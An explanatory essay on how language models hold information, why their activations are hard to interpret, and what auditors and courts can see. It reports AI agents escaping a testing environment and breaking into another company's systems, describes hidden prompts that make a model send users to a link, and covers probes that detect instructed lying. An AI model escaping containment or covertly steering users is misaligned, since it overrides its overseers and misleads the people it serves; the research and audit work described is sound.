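# What language models know internally, why it cannot be read directly, and who answers for their outputs

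## How a language model holds information, and who can see it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates what text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. During training, an automatic procedure gradually adjusts billions of numbers until the program predicts an enormous body of text well. Whatever the model has picked up about France, chemistry or a private citizen is stored in those numbers, without anyone having typed it in. The developer can print out all these numbers, but its engineers mostly cannot point to the ones that hold a particular fact. They also often cannot tell whether the model's internal state carried information that its answer left out. When an answer does harm, these gaps in their knowledge become a moral and legal problem as well as a scientific one.

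### One prompt from start to finish

A language model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt "The capital of France is" probably makes five tokens, one per word. Rarer names are split into fragments. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The two models in the study, GPT-2 and GPT-J, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens.

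Each token then turns into a vector, which is simply a list of numbers, by lookup in a table. The vector passes through a stack of layers (48 in that version of GPT-2, 28 in GPT-J), and each layer adds something to it:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$. The term $a$ comes from the layer's attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "is" can include information from "France". The term $m$ comes from the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token's vector at a time. These vectors are the model's activations.

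After the last layer, the program multiplies the vector for "is" by one more fixed matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If only three tokens existed, with scores of 5 for "Paris", 4 for "the" and 1 for "Lyon", their probabilities would be about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again with six tokens instead of five. Paying customers can adjust the probabilities. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its programming interfaces, describes a "temperature" setting from 0 to 2, where low values make the output more predictable.

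A reader therefore sees one draw from a very long list, which can be misleading. *Directional Routing in Transformers* (2026) reports results for this same prompt on an experimental model with an extra component, routing, in its layers. The model's top prediction was "the", a reasonable continuation (as in "the city of Paris"), while "Paris" got a probability of 0.00119, about 1 in 840. Switching routing off lowered the score for "Paris" from 4.73 to −6.21, and the scores for the right answers to all eight factual prompts tested collapsed in the same way. The model's computation had been raising the score for "Paris", although this could not be seen from the most likely next word.

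Researchers can also inspect earlier layers by applying the final matrix to their vectors, a technique called the logit lens. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) shows such a readout for a model named Ministral on the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of Paris". At the token "of", just before the answer, the top-scoring word is "sorts" at layer 0, "city" at layers 23 and 24, and "Paris" at layer 25 and still at layer 34. Early words can be irrelevant because a first-layer vector encodes little more than which token it came from, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study that worked with Anthropic's Claude. But the lens also assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates, and where that is false, it returns gibberish even if the vector holds a lot of information.

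To find out where an answer like "Paris" comes from, Geva and colleagues took roughly 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly, and blocked the flow of information between chosen tokens. Blocking the flow from the subject (here "France") to the last token in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the flow from the rest of the prompt to the last token, at earlier layers, lowered that probability by 35% to 45%. From these and related tests, they inferred a sequence of steps. Early layers add related information to the subject's vector, so that the vector for "Iron Man" in GPT-2 scores high on "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The relation ("capital of") then reaches the last token, and attention in the upper layers extracts the matching attribute. They saw this last step in about 70% of predictions.

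The parts of a model that recall facts differ between models, so even a thorough map of one may be wrong for another. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models and confirmed that early MLPs play a large part in recalling facts in the GPT and LLaMA families. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more.

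### Weights, activations and directions

A model's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every user and prompt. Activations exist only while the model processes a particular text. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) illustrates the difference with the basketball player Michael Jordan. The weights store the association between his name and basketball whether or not anyone has mentioned him, but it appears in the activations only when a prompt triggers it. In Beckmann's idealised version, an activation that stands for "Michael Jordan" multiplies a row of stored weights, and the product adds "plays basketball" to the running vector. The simplest association could take a single weight, though in real models the things being associated are usually spread across many neurons.

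In some of Meta's Llama models, one token's activation at one layer contains 4,096 numbers. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, called the latent space. The 2025 essay *LLMs and Beyond* lists several near-synonyms for this term, including "embedding space", "hidden space" and "activation space". A property of the text often corresponds to a direction in this space. Beckmann compares each direction to a slider that the layers push up or down as the property is more or less present.

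Researchers call such a property a feature, but they use the word loosely. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, object that it sometimes means the thing inside the model and sometimes the thing in the world that it stands for. They distinguish the two with terms from philosophy. The vehicle is what carries the information, here the direction, and the content is what the vehicle represents, such as "this text concerns France".

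Three dimensions are enough to see how it works. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the direction for "concerns France" is (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), and that some sentence produces the activation (3, 1, −1). Multiply the matching numbers and add up:

$$3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 1 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + (-1) \times \left(-\tfrac{1}{3}\right) = 3$$

The slider is at 3. A second sentence, with the activation (1, −2, 2), gives about −1.33. Mathematicians call this operation projection, and the result measures how far the activation lies along the direction.

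In practice, the researcher has to find the direction from data. She collects sentences, labels each one as being about France or not, records the model's activations, and has a computer find the weighting that best separates the two groups. The result is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. A common kind adds a constant $b$ to the projection $s$ and converts the sum into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-(s+b)})$. With $b = -1$, the two sentences above get 0.88 and 0.09. She then tests the probe on sentences that weren't used to train it.

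Researchers usually measure a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose two sentences about France score 3 and 0.5, and two sentences about other things score 1 and −1.3. The France sentence scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Compared with a database, and with a person

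A database would hold the same fact as a record with fields for the country (France), the capital (Paris) and perhaps a source and a date. A clerk can look up the record, correct it, or delete it and check that it is gone. *LLMs and Beyond* argues that a conventional language model allows none of this, because its knowledge is stored in blocks of billions of parameters, "each meaningless in itself", with no link from an assertion to a source and no tractable way to make corrections. The last point is slightly overstated, since researchers do edit facts by changing selected weights. Choe and colleagues give that as a reason for finding out where facts are stored. But the editor has to find those weights first, and afterwards there is still no record to inspect.

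A person who states that Paris is the capital of France can usually add how they came to think so and what would change their mind. A model can also give reasons when asked, often good ones, but it produces them the same way it produced the answer, by repeatedly scoring possible next tokens and drawing one. Nothing in that process guarantees that the reasons describe the computation that gave "Paris" the highest score. People also make up reasons after the fact. A model with a search engine can cite a web page, but then the support for the answer comes from the page rather than the weights. The mechanics alone do not settle whether holding information in weights counts as knowledge, because that depends on what knowledge requires.

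### Who can see what

| Who | What they can observe |
|---|---|
| User of a chat service | The text of the answer, sometimes with some of the intermediate reasoning |
| Customer of a programming interface (API) | The text and, for some models, token probabilities |
| Anyone running a model with public weights | Weights and activations, but often not the training data |
| Developer | Weights, activations, training data, internal test results |
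| Outside auditor | Whatever the developer grants |
| Court | Whatever the parties produce or the law compels them to disclose |

Token probabilities are harder to get than the table suggests. OpenAI's interface has an option to return them, but OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove it unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that setting. Anthropic's documentation from the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for customers who reach Claude through OpenAI's software, lists a request for probabilities as "ignored". Developers have a commercial reason to withhold them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and architecture.

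Auditors describe their access to a model in terms taken from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to submit inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as token probabilities or certain activations. White-box access covers the whole system, including the weights, and lets auditors train the model further. The paper also defines outside-the-box access, which covers documents, code, training data and the company's own test results.

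Their title states their view of black-box audits, and one of their reasons is that there are far too many possible inputs to cover. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum any auditor should get, since repeated queries at least give evidence of how the system behaves in practice. The two positions are compatible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes that minimum as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Charnock and colleagues complain that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. They also note that two outside testers, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

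Outsiders' access can be limited even after something has gone wrong. OpenAI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions that both sides had agreed in advance. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. A court may get more access, because it can sometimes compel disclosure. Casper and colleagues mention the EU's product liability rules, which may require a company to disclose evidence to a claimant.

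Goyal and colleagues also measured how much deeper access helps in detecting lies. They trained probes on four models with public weights. In the training data, a lie was a wrong answer the model gave when instructed to deceive, to a question it otherwise answered correctly. With 3,000 transcripts but no activations, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.90. With only 100 transcripts plus the activations of a single layer, they reached 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and that layer, 0.98. The gain varied by model, with text alone reaching 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. On other kinds of lie, the average fell to 0.67 even with full access. When the lie was an answer the model gave only under pressure, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance.

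Getting access to the numbers and understanding them are separate obstacles, as that drop illustrates. The researchers could read every activation but could only suggest what the probes had picked up, perhaps a trace of the instruction to lie. For the five tokens of the France prompt, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions produces 5 × 32 × 4,096 = 655,360 numbers, counting just one vector per token per layer, and none of them is labelled. Williams and colleagues note that neurons and individual parameters often don't match any meaningful role, and many researchers think that models store more features than they have dimensions, so that the directions overlap (superposition). Even a method that works well on an open model is no use to an auditor who may only send questions to a closed one.

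Suppose an employer reads in a model's output that a job applicant has a criminal conviction, when he has none. A regulator may demand an explanation from the developer. This is a matter of accountability, the duty of a person or organisation to explain their conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. A person is morally responsible for the harm when it would be fitting to blame them for it, which normally depends on what they knew and could control. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for a harm or to stop it, and a company can be liable even if its staff did nothing wrong.

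## Why activations are visible but hard to interpret

The developer of the model that invented a job applicant's conviction could rerun the prompt and print every activation. To explain the error, its engineers would have to work out which numbers represented "conviction". They could start by checking which texts raise each neuron, the researchers' term for a single coordinate. This often fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

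Sometimes a neuron responds to several features only because the features' directions don't line up with the neurons' axes. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two features that lie along perpendicular directions, both turned 45 degrees from the neurons' axes. Each neuron responds to both features, but rotating the axes separates them without losing information. The problem is worse with superposition, where features outnumber dimensions. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions, so some features must overlap.

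### Three features in a plane

Shi and colleagues work through a case small enough to draw. Three directions of length 1 lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

Suppose three directions stand for the features "concerns France", "concerns law" and "concerns sport". The activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A researcher reads the features back by projecting the activation onto each direction.

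| Strengths of France, law, sport | Activation | Projections |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2, 1, 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |

A text that is only about France also registers as −0.5 on law and sport. A text about all three equally gives the same activation as one about none of them, so no method of reading the activation can tell the two apart. Similarly, an activation of (1, 0) could come from France alone or from a mixture of all three.

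The ambiguity goes away if strengths are never negative and at most one feature is active at a time. Then (1, 0) can only mean France at strength 1. We can find this answer by projecting the activation onto each direction and replacing negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. When two features are active, this method still identifies the right ones but gives only half their strength.

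Real features are probably sparse, since most texts have nothing to do with most topics. Shi and colleagues calculate how much sparsity helps when two features share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Each feature is on or off independently of the other, and the ReLU rule fails only when both are on. If each is on 1% of the time, the rule accounts for about 99% of the variation in each feature. A purely linear readout, like the projection inside a simple probe, never accounts for more than half, however rare the features are. A low score from a linear probe therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing.

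Overlaps are also much smaller in high-dimensional spaces. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64, compared with 1/2 in the plane. Compressed sensing studies how to recover sparse signals from fewer measurements than unknowns. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) gives the field's rule of thumb that, for *n* possible features with *k* active at once, the number of dimensions should be at least about *k* ln(*n*/*k*). With 131,072 features and 100 active, that is about 720, ignoring a constant factor. But the rule only covers recovering the strengths of features whose directions are already known. In a trained language model, nobody knows the directions or how many there are.

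### Sparse autoencoders

Anthropic researchers set out the superposition hypothesis in 2022, using tiny networks trained on features the researchers had chosen. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes how AI safety researchers then borrowed compressed sensing and a technique for learning unknown directions from data. This led to the sparse autoencoder (SAE), and by 2024 researchers had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

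An SAE is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It turns an activation $x$ into a longer list of strengths $z$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the SAE's estimates of the feature directions. In the standard version, training minimises

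$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

where the first term measures how badly the rebuilt activation fits and the second charges for every active feature. In the example above, France at strength 1 and the mixture 2, 1, 1 both rebuild (1, 0) perfectly. The first costs λ and the second costs 4λ, so training favours the first. The SAE thus assumes sparsity from the start. If a model's computation really did use the mixture, the SAE would still report France alone.

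Researchers can't easily check whether the directions a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds are the model's own, because nobody has a list of the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. They trained four types of SAE on these activations. When all features were equally common, one type (TopK) recovered 99.9% of them, while another (BatchTopK) recovered 3 out of 3,200. Yet BatchTopK's reconstructions accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations, which researchers would normally consider reasonably good.

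They then made some features much rarer than others, as in real text. TopK's recovery fell to 43%, and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of it among the most common features. This matters for questions about individuals because a feature for one private citizen's record, if a model has one, would presumably be among the rarest.

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with restricted versions, in which some parts were fixed at random values or kept close to them. The restricted versions scored about as well on the usual tests, although they should have done much worse if those tests measured real discovery. In one test, another language model described each feature in words and then used the description to predict which texts activate it. The restricted versions scored 0.87 and the ordinary ones 0.90. On editing facts by changing features, the restricted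 versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

The directions in the strongest handicapped version were only partly random, since each could move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. That is a lot of freedom in the 2,304 dimensions of one of the models tested, where random directions are nearly perpendicular. When the directions could not move at all, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. So the ordinary SAEs had probably learned something, but the usual scores are poor evidence of what they learned. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method.

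Their review of other work from 2025 also reports that SAEs generalised poorly to new tasks, performed worse than other methods in practical applications, and gave different features when training started from different random numbers. But according to Shi and colleagues, SAE features have helped to detect or change particular behaviours in particular settings. Researchers also tend to count a feature as found when an SAE direction points nearly the same way as a known one. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) objects that they do not routinely check whether changing each feature has any effect.

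### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Even a perfect list of features would not show how a model gets from its input to its answer. Researchers usually look for a simple algorithm that describes the computation, and often write as though only one exists. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's criteria single out one explanation. They applied the statistical concept of identifiability to explanations. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it.

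Their main example is a network trained to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One method is to check whether at least one input is 1, then rule out the case where both are. Another is to check for A without B and for B without A, and output 1 if either check succeeds. The two methods agree on all four possible inputs, but only the first includes a step that detects when both inputs are 1.

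The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, meaning subsets of neurons and connections that compute XOR correctly on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to assign a logical operation to every neuron, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

A stricter approach is to start from a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that correspond to its steps. The match counts as perfect only if changing those neurons alters the output exactly as the algorithm predicts. One study tested just two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm, so the interventions did not show which one the network actually used.

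As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, but it stayed well above one. This reduction offers some hope for language models, which perform many tasks. A larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can run the same exhaustive search on a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might shrink at that scale, but say that someone would have to show why.

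Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells and molecules, and the best description depends on its purpose. This argument works well when researchers find broader and finer versions of the same feature. It works less well for XOR, where the competing explanations are at the same level of detail and contradict each other about what the network computes. Someone who only wants to predict or control the output can use either explanation. But in a dispute over whether a model represented an applicant's clean record before it reported a conviction, two equally good explanations could lead to opposite conclusions.

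Two position papers from 2026 respond by asking researchers to say exactly what their evidence supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a ladder of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrate it with a model's refusal of harmful requests:

- **Association.** Some pattern in the activations predicts refusal. This shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, though the pattern may have no part in causing it.
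- **Intervention.** Changing the pattern changes how often the model refuses. This supports a causal claim for the prompts tested, but the pattern need not be the only mechanism, and the effect may disappear on new kinds of prompt.
- **Counterfactual.** On one particular prompt, where a user had tricked the model into a harmful answer, a certain change would have made it refuse.

Evidence for a claim on one rung does not establish a claim on the next. Questions about blame usually concern a single incident, which puts them on the top rung, where Joshi and colleagues consider claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. What researchers can establish also depends on what they can vary. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. If the sentiment and topic of texts always change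 together in the data, analysis cannot show which of the two a direction represents.

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that interpretability researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims, as econometricians do. They should also test at least one assumption and explain what changes if it fails. For example, using an SAE to explain behaviour assumes that the model itself uses the SAE's directions and that no important ones are missing. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 experiment in which Leask and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one.

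None of the ten papers they audited had a section on such assumptions, and five treated a good test score as enough to support a causal claim. They chose the ten deliberately, so the figures don't show how common the practice is. A second audit covered 30 papers but used only titles, abstracts and publication details, where a section on assumptions would be unlikely to appear. Regardless of these counts, passing the tests cannot be enough to identify a network's algorithm, because the XOR network passed every test for two incompatible algorithms.

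### Recovering a state from the output

Control engineers often cannot measure a machine's internal state directly. They call a system observable if its outputs determine that state, so that no two different histories of internal states could have produced the same outputs. *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to language models.

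The theorem treats the context window as the state, meaning the *c* tokens of text from which the model computes its next token. It concerns a slightly weaker property, reconstructibility, which means that an observer can recover the current state but not necessarily the starting one. After *t* tokens of output, an observer can reconstruct the last *t* entries in the window, and after *c* tokens, the whole window.

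*Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the proof in a few lines. Each new token enters the window and pushes out the oldest one. Suppose the window holds five tokens and the observer has not seen the prompt. When the model writes "Paris", she knows one entry, and after four more tokens she knows all five. If she wrote the prompt herself, she knew the whole window from the start, and the model is fully observable. The same tokens and weights always give the same activations, so the same text cannot have two different internal histories.

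The theorem requires that the model feeds only text tokens back into itself, has no other memory, and shows the observer everything it writes. It also assumes a fixed rule for choosing each token, though random sampling should not affect the argument, since the observer sees which token was chosen. Even when these conditions hold, a customer of a closed model may have text that determines every activation and still be unable to compute any of them, because she doesn't have the weights.

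Hidden instructions break these conditions. Providers often put a system prompt, which the user may not see, before the user's text. Liu and colleagues tried 100 different one-token system prompts and compared up to 100 tokens of output, choosing the most likely token at each step. The largest group of system prompts that produced identical text contained about 35% of them in GPT-2 and about 20% in LLaMA-2-7B. In a test with 1,000 system prompts, an optimised user prompt cut the largest group in GPT-2 to about 1%. These are old models with unrealistically short system prompts, so the percentages are weak evidence about current services. Reasoning that a service does not display would break the conditions for the same reason as a hidden system prompt.

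Observability can also fail if the model feeds back something that carries more information than a token. Liu and colleagues prove this by constructing a model that feeds a vector directly back into itself and whose visible output never changes, whatever state it starts in. They also gave GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B a simple memory that carried a blend of likely tokens forward, and again found that different internal histories could produce identical text.

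Somebody could exploit this. Researchers built a hidden prompt for LLaMA-2-7B out of numbers that match no word, then asked the model whether large language models are dangerous. The first sentence of its answer was identical to the normal one, but the model then told the user to visit a link. Finding such prompts took less than ten minutes on ordinary graphics cards and didn't change the model's weights.

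Someone who has the activations can also work backwards to the text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different prompts almost always give different activations at the last token. Two prompts could give the same activations only for a vanishingly small set of weights, which they show ordinary training does not produce. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no such matches. Their algorithm recovers a prompt from the activations of one layer by trying possible first tokens until one reproduces the first vector, then moving on to the second. Given the activations for the France prompt, it would return "The capital of France is". *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the model's output probabilities, but notes that the mathematics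 ignores the limited precision with which real models store numbers.

This sort of recovery returns the exact text that went in, but it doesn't show how the model interpreted that text. Liu and colleagues define the meaning of a text, for a given model, as the set of all texts that produce the same output vector. If different texts almost never produce the same vector, then nearly every text has its own meaning, and "The capital of France is" means something different from "France's capital is". To understand an activation, a researcher instead has to find out what it has in common with other activations and which of those similarities affect the answer. The regulator in the conviction case could use the weights and a complete record of the text to recompute every activation behind the false statement, but she would still need a way to tell whether any of them represented the applicant's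 clean record.

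## Measuring knowledge that does not appear in the output

The regulator could test whether the model represented the applicant's clean record by giving it two statements, one that he has a conviction and one that he has none. She could check whether its activations favour the true statement more strongly than its output does. Researchers have run this kind of test on thousands of simpler facts. Some conclude that models hold much more knowledge than they express, and others find almost no difference. Their results depend heavily on how they measure the output.

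### Counting pairs of answers

One answer is weak evidence of what a model knows. Because the program draws tokens at random, the output can name the wrong city even when the model gives the right one a fairly high probability, or name the right one by luck. Earlier work, including a study by Orgad and colleagues, had hinted that activations contain information missing from the answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured this by examining how a model ranks many possible answers to the same question.

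They start from a fact, such as that the capital of France is Paris, and collect plausible answers to a question about it. Some answers are correct ("Paris", "the city of Paris") and others are wrong but of the right type ("Lyon", "London"). A scoring method $S$ uses the model to give each answer a number. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that method, is the share of correct-wrong pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher number:

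$$K(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\,\tilde a)\,\in\,\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[\,S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\,\right]$$

Here $q$ is the question and $\Omega$ is the set of all pairs $(a, \tilde a)$ of a correct answer and a wrong answer. The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question.

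Two correct and three wrong answers make 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. Suppose three scoring methods rank them as follows:

| Method | Ranking, highest score first | Pairs in the right order | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **Paris**, Lyon, Marseille, London, **the city of Paris** | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| B | Lyon, **Paris**, **the city of Paris**, Marseille, London | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| C | **Paris**, **the city of Paris**, Lyon, Marseille, London | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |

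Gekhman and colleagues use the same rankings in an appendix, but divide by 10, the number of pairs among five answers, although their definition gives 6. Method A puts a correct answer first and method B does not, yet B scores higher because A fails to recognise the second correct wording. K therefore does not measure the accuracy a user would experience. Gekhman and colleagues defend K on the grounds that people also use models to check answers, and a checker has to recognise a correct answer however someone phrases it.

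A scoring method is external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it can also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method satisfies

$$\overline{K}(\text{internal}) > \max_{S \text{ external}} \overline{K}(S) + \Delta$$

where the bar means an average over the facts and Δ is a margin large enough to rule out chance differences. If A were the best external method and B an internal one, the gap would be 0.17, or 33% of A's score.

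The definition requires only one internal method, but that method has to beat every external method, including ones nobody has thought of. An experiment can try only a few of these. Gekhman and colleagues call their results a lower bound because a better probe might find more knowledge, but a better external method could also shrink the gap between internal and external results.

For customers of closed models who cannot obtain token probabilities, some of a model's "external" knowledge is out of reach too.

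### A thousand answers to each question

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked whom a person is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. Each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added its single most likely answer. If the reference answer was still missing, as it was for 64% of questions, they added that too. Another language model graded the answers. The researchers checked 1,080 of its grades by hand and estimated that it was right more than 99% of the time.

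The study compared three external scores. The first is the probability of the answer's tokens given the question, and the second is that probability adjusted for length. The third, called P(True), is the probability that the model says yes when it is shown a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct.

A linear probe computed the internal score from the activations the model produces when it processes a question and an answer together. The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. The training and test questions shared no facts, so the probe could not learn the test answers during training. In a check with one correct and one wrong answer per question, the probe was right 64% of the time, while classifiers that saw only the words did no better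 than chance.

One of their examples is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's scores were:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
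| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma would usually answer "BMW". The probe ranks both correct answers highest, so by the definition Gemma has perfect internal knowledge of this fact. But the probe gives "Volvo" a score of only 0.080, and even "Volvo Buses" scores below 0.5. Someone who used the probe to judge either answer alone, with a cut-off of 0.5, would conclude that the answer was wrong. Perfect knowledge here means correctly ranking a list of candidates that someone has to supply.

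The probe beat the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type, and every difference was statistically significant. The average relative gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama, or 40% across the three. These percentages show how much higher internal K was than external K, not the share of a model's knowledge that is missing from its output. For example, an external K of 0.50 with a gap of 57% would give an internal K of about 0.79.

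P(True) was the best external score every time, and Llama's gap is small largely because P(True) worked well on it. Without that prompt, the experiment would have shown much more hidden knowledge in Llama. A smaller test on Qwen3-32B, a larger model, gave a gap of 12.5% with 200 sampled answers per question.

For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In about one in six of these, or 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the reference answer above every wrong one. Counting only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2% of all questions. Luck presumably explains a few of these cases, since a random score would rank the right answer above nine wrong ones a tenth of the time.

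The probe improved accuracy less than one would expect from the gaps in K. The most likely answer was correct for 21.2% of questions, averaged over the three models. When the probe chose among the 1,000 samples, the average rose to 23.7%. Gemma, which had the largest gap, improved only from 22.7% to 23.7%, while Llama improved from 22.1% to 25.4%. Adding the reference answers missing from the samples would have raised the average to 32.0%, but this is possible only when the answers are already known.

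### How the output baseline changes the verdict

The probe also had an advantage unrelated to activations, because it was trained on 2,000 questions with marked answers and the three external scores had no training. *Inside-Out* at least compares the probe with several uses of the token probabilities, while *Revealing economic facts* (2025) uses a weaker baseline, the model's written answer. In that study, a linear model trained on activations and a few dozen known values often gave more accurate estimates of economic statistics than the written answers, across language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. This is useful for filling in missing data, but better use of the language model's output might have worked as well.

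Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, compared token probabilities with a single internal direction for correct answers, in five models with one to eight billion parameters. They computed the direction from 50 questions with known answers. For each question they took the activation for the correct answer and subtracted the average activation for the wrong ones:

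$$d = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\left(h(q_i, a_i) - \text{mean}_{w}\, h(q_i, w)\right)$$

Here $h$ is the activation at the last token of a question and answer, scaled to length 1, and $w$ runs over the wrong answers. To answer a new question, they projected each candidate answer's activation onto this direction and picked the answer with the highest projection.

Their baseline picks the answer whose text has the highest probability. For the question about France, it would compare how likely "Paris" and "Lyon" are to follow the question. On a benchmark of science questions, Gemma-2-2B scored 44.4% with this baseline and 66.5% with the direction. This comparison alone would suggest that the model knew far more than it expressed.

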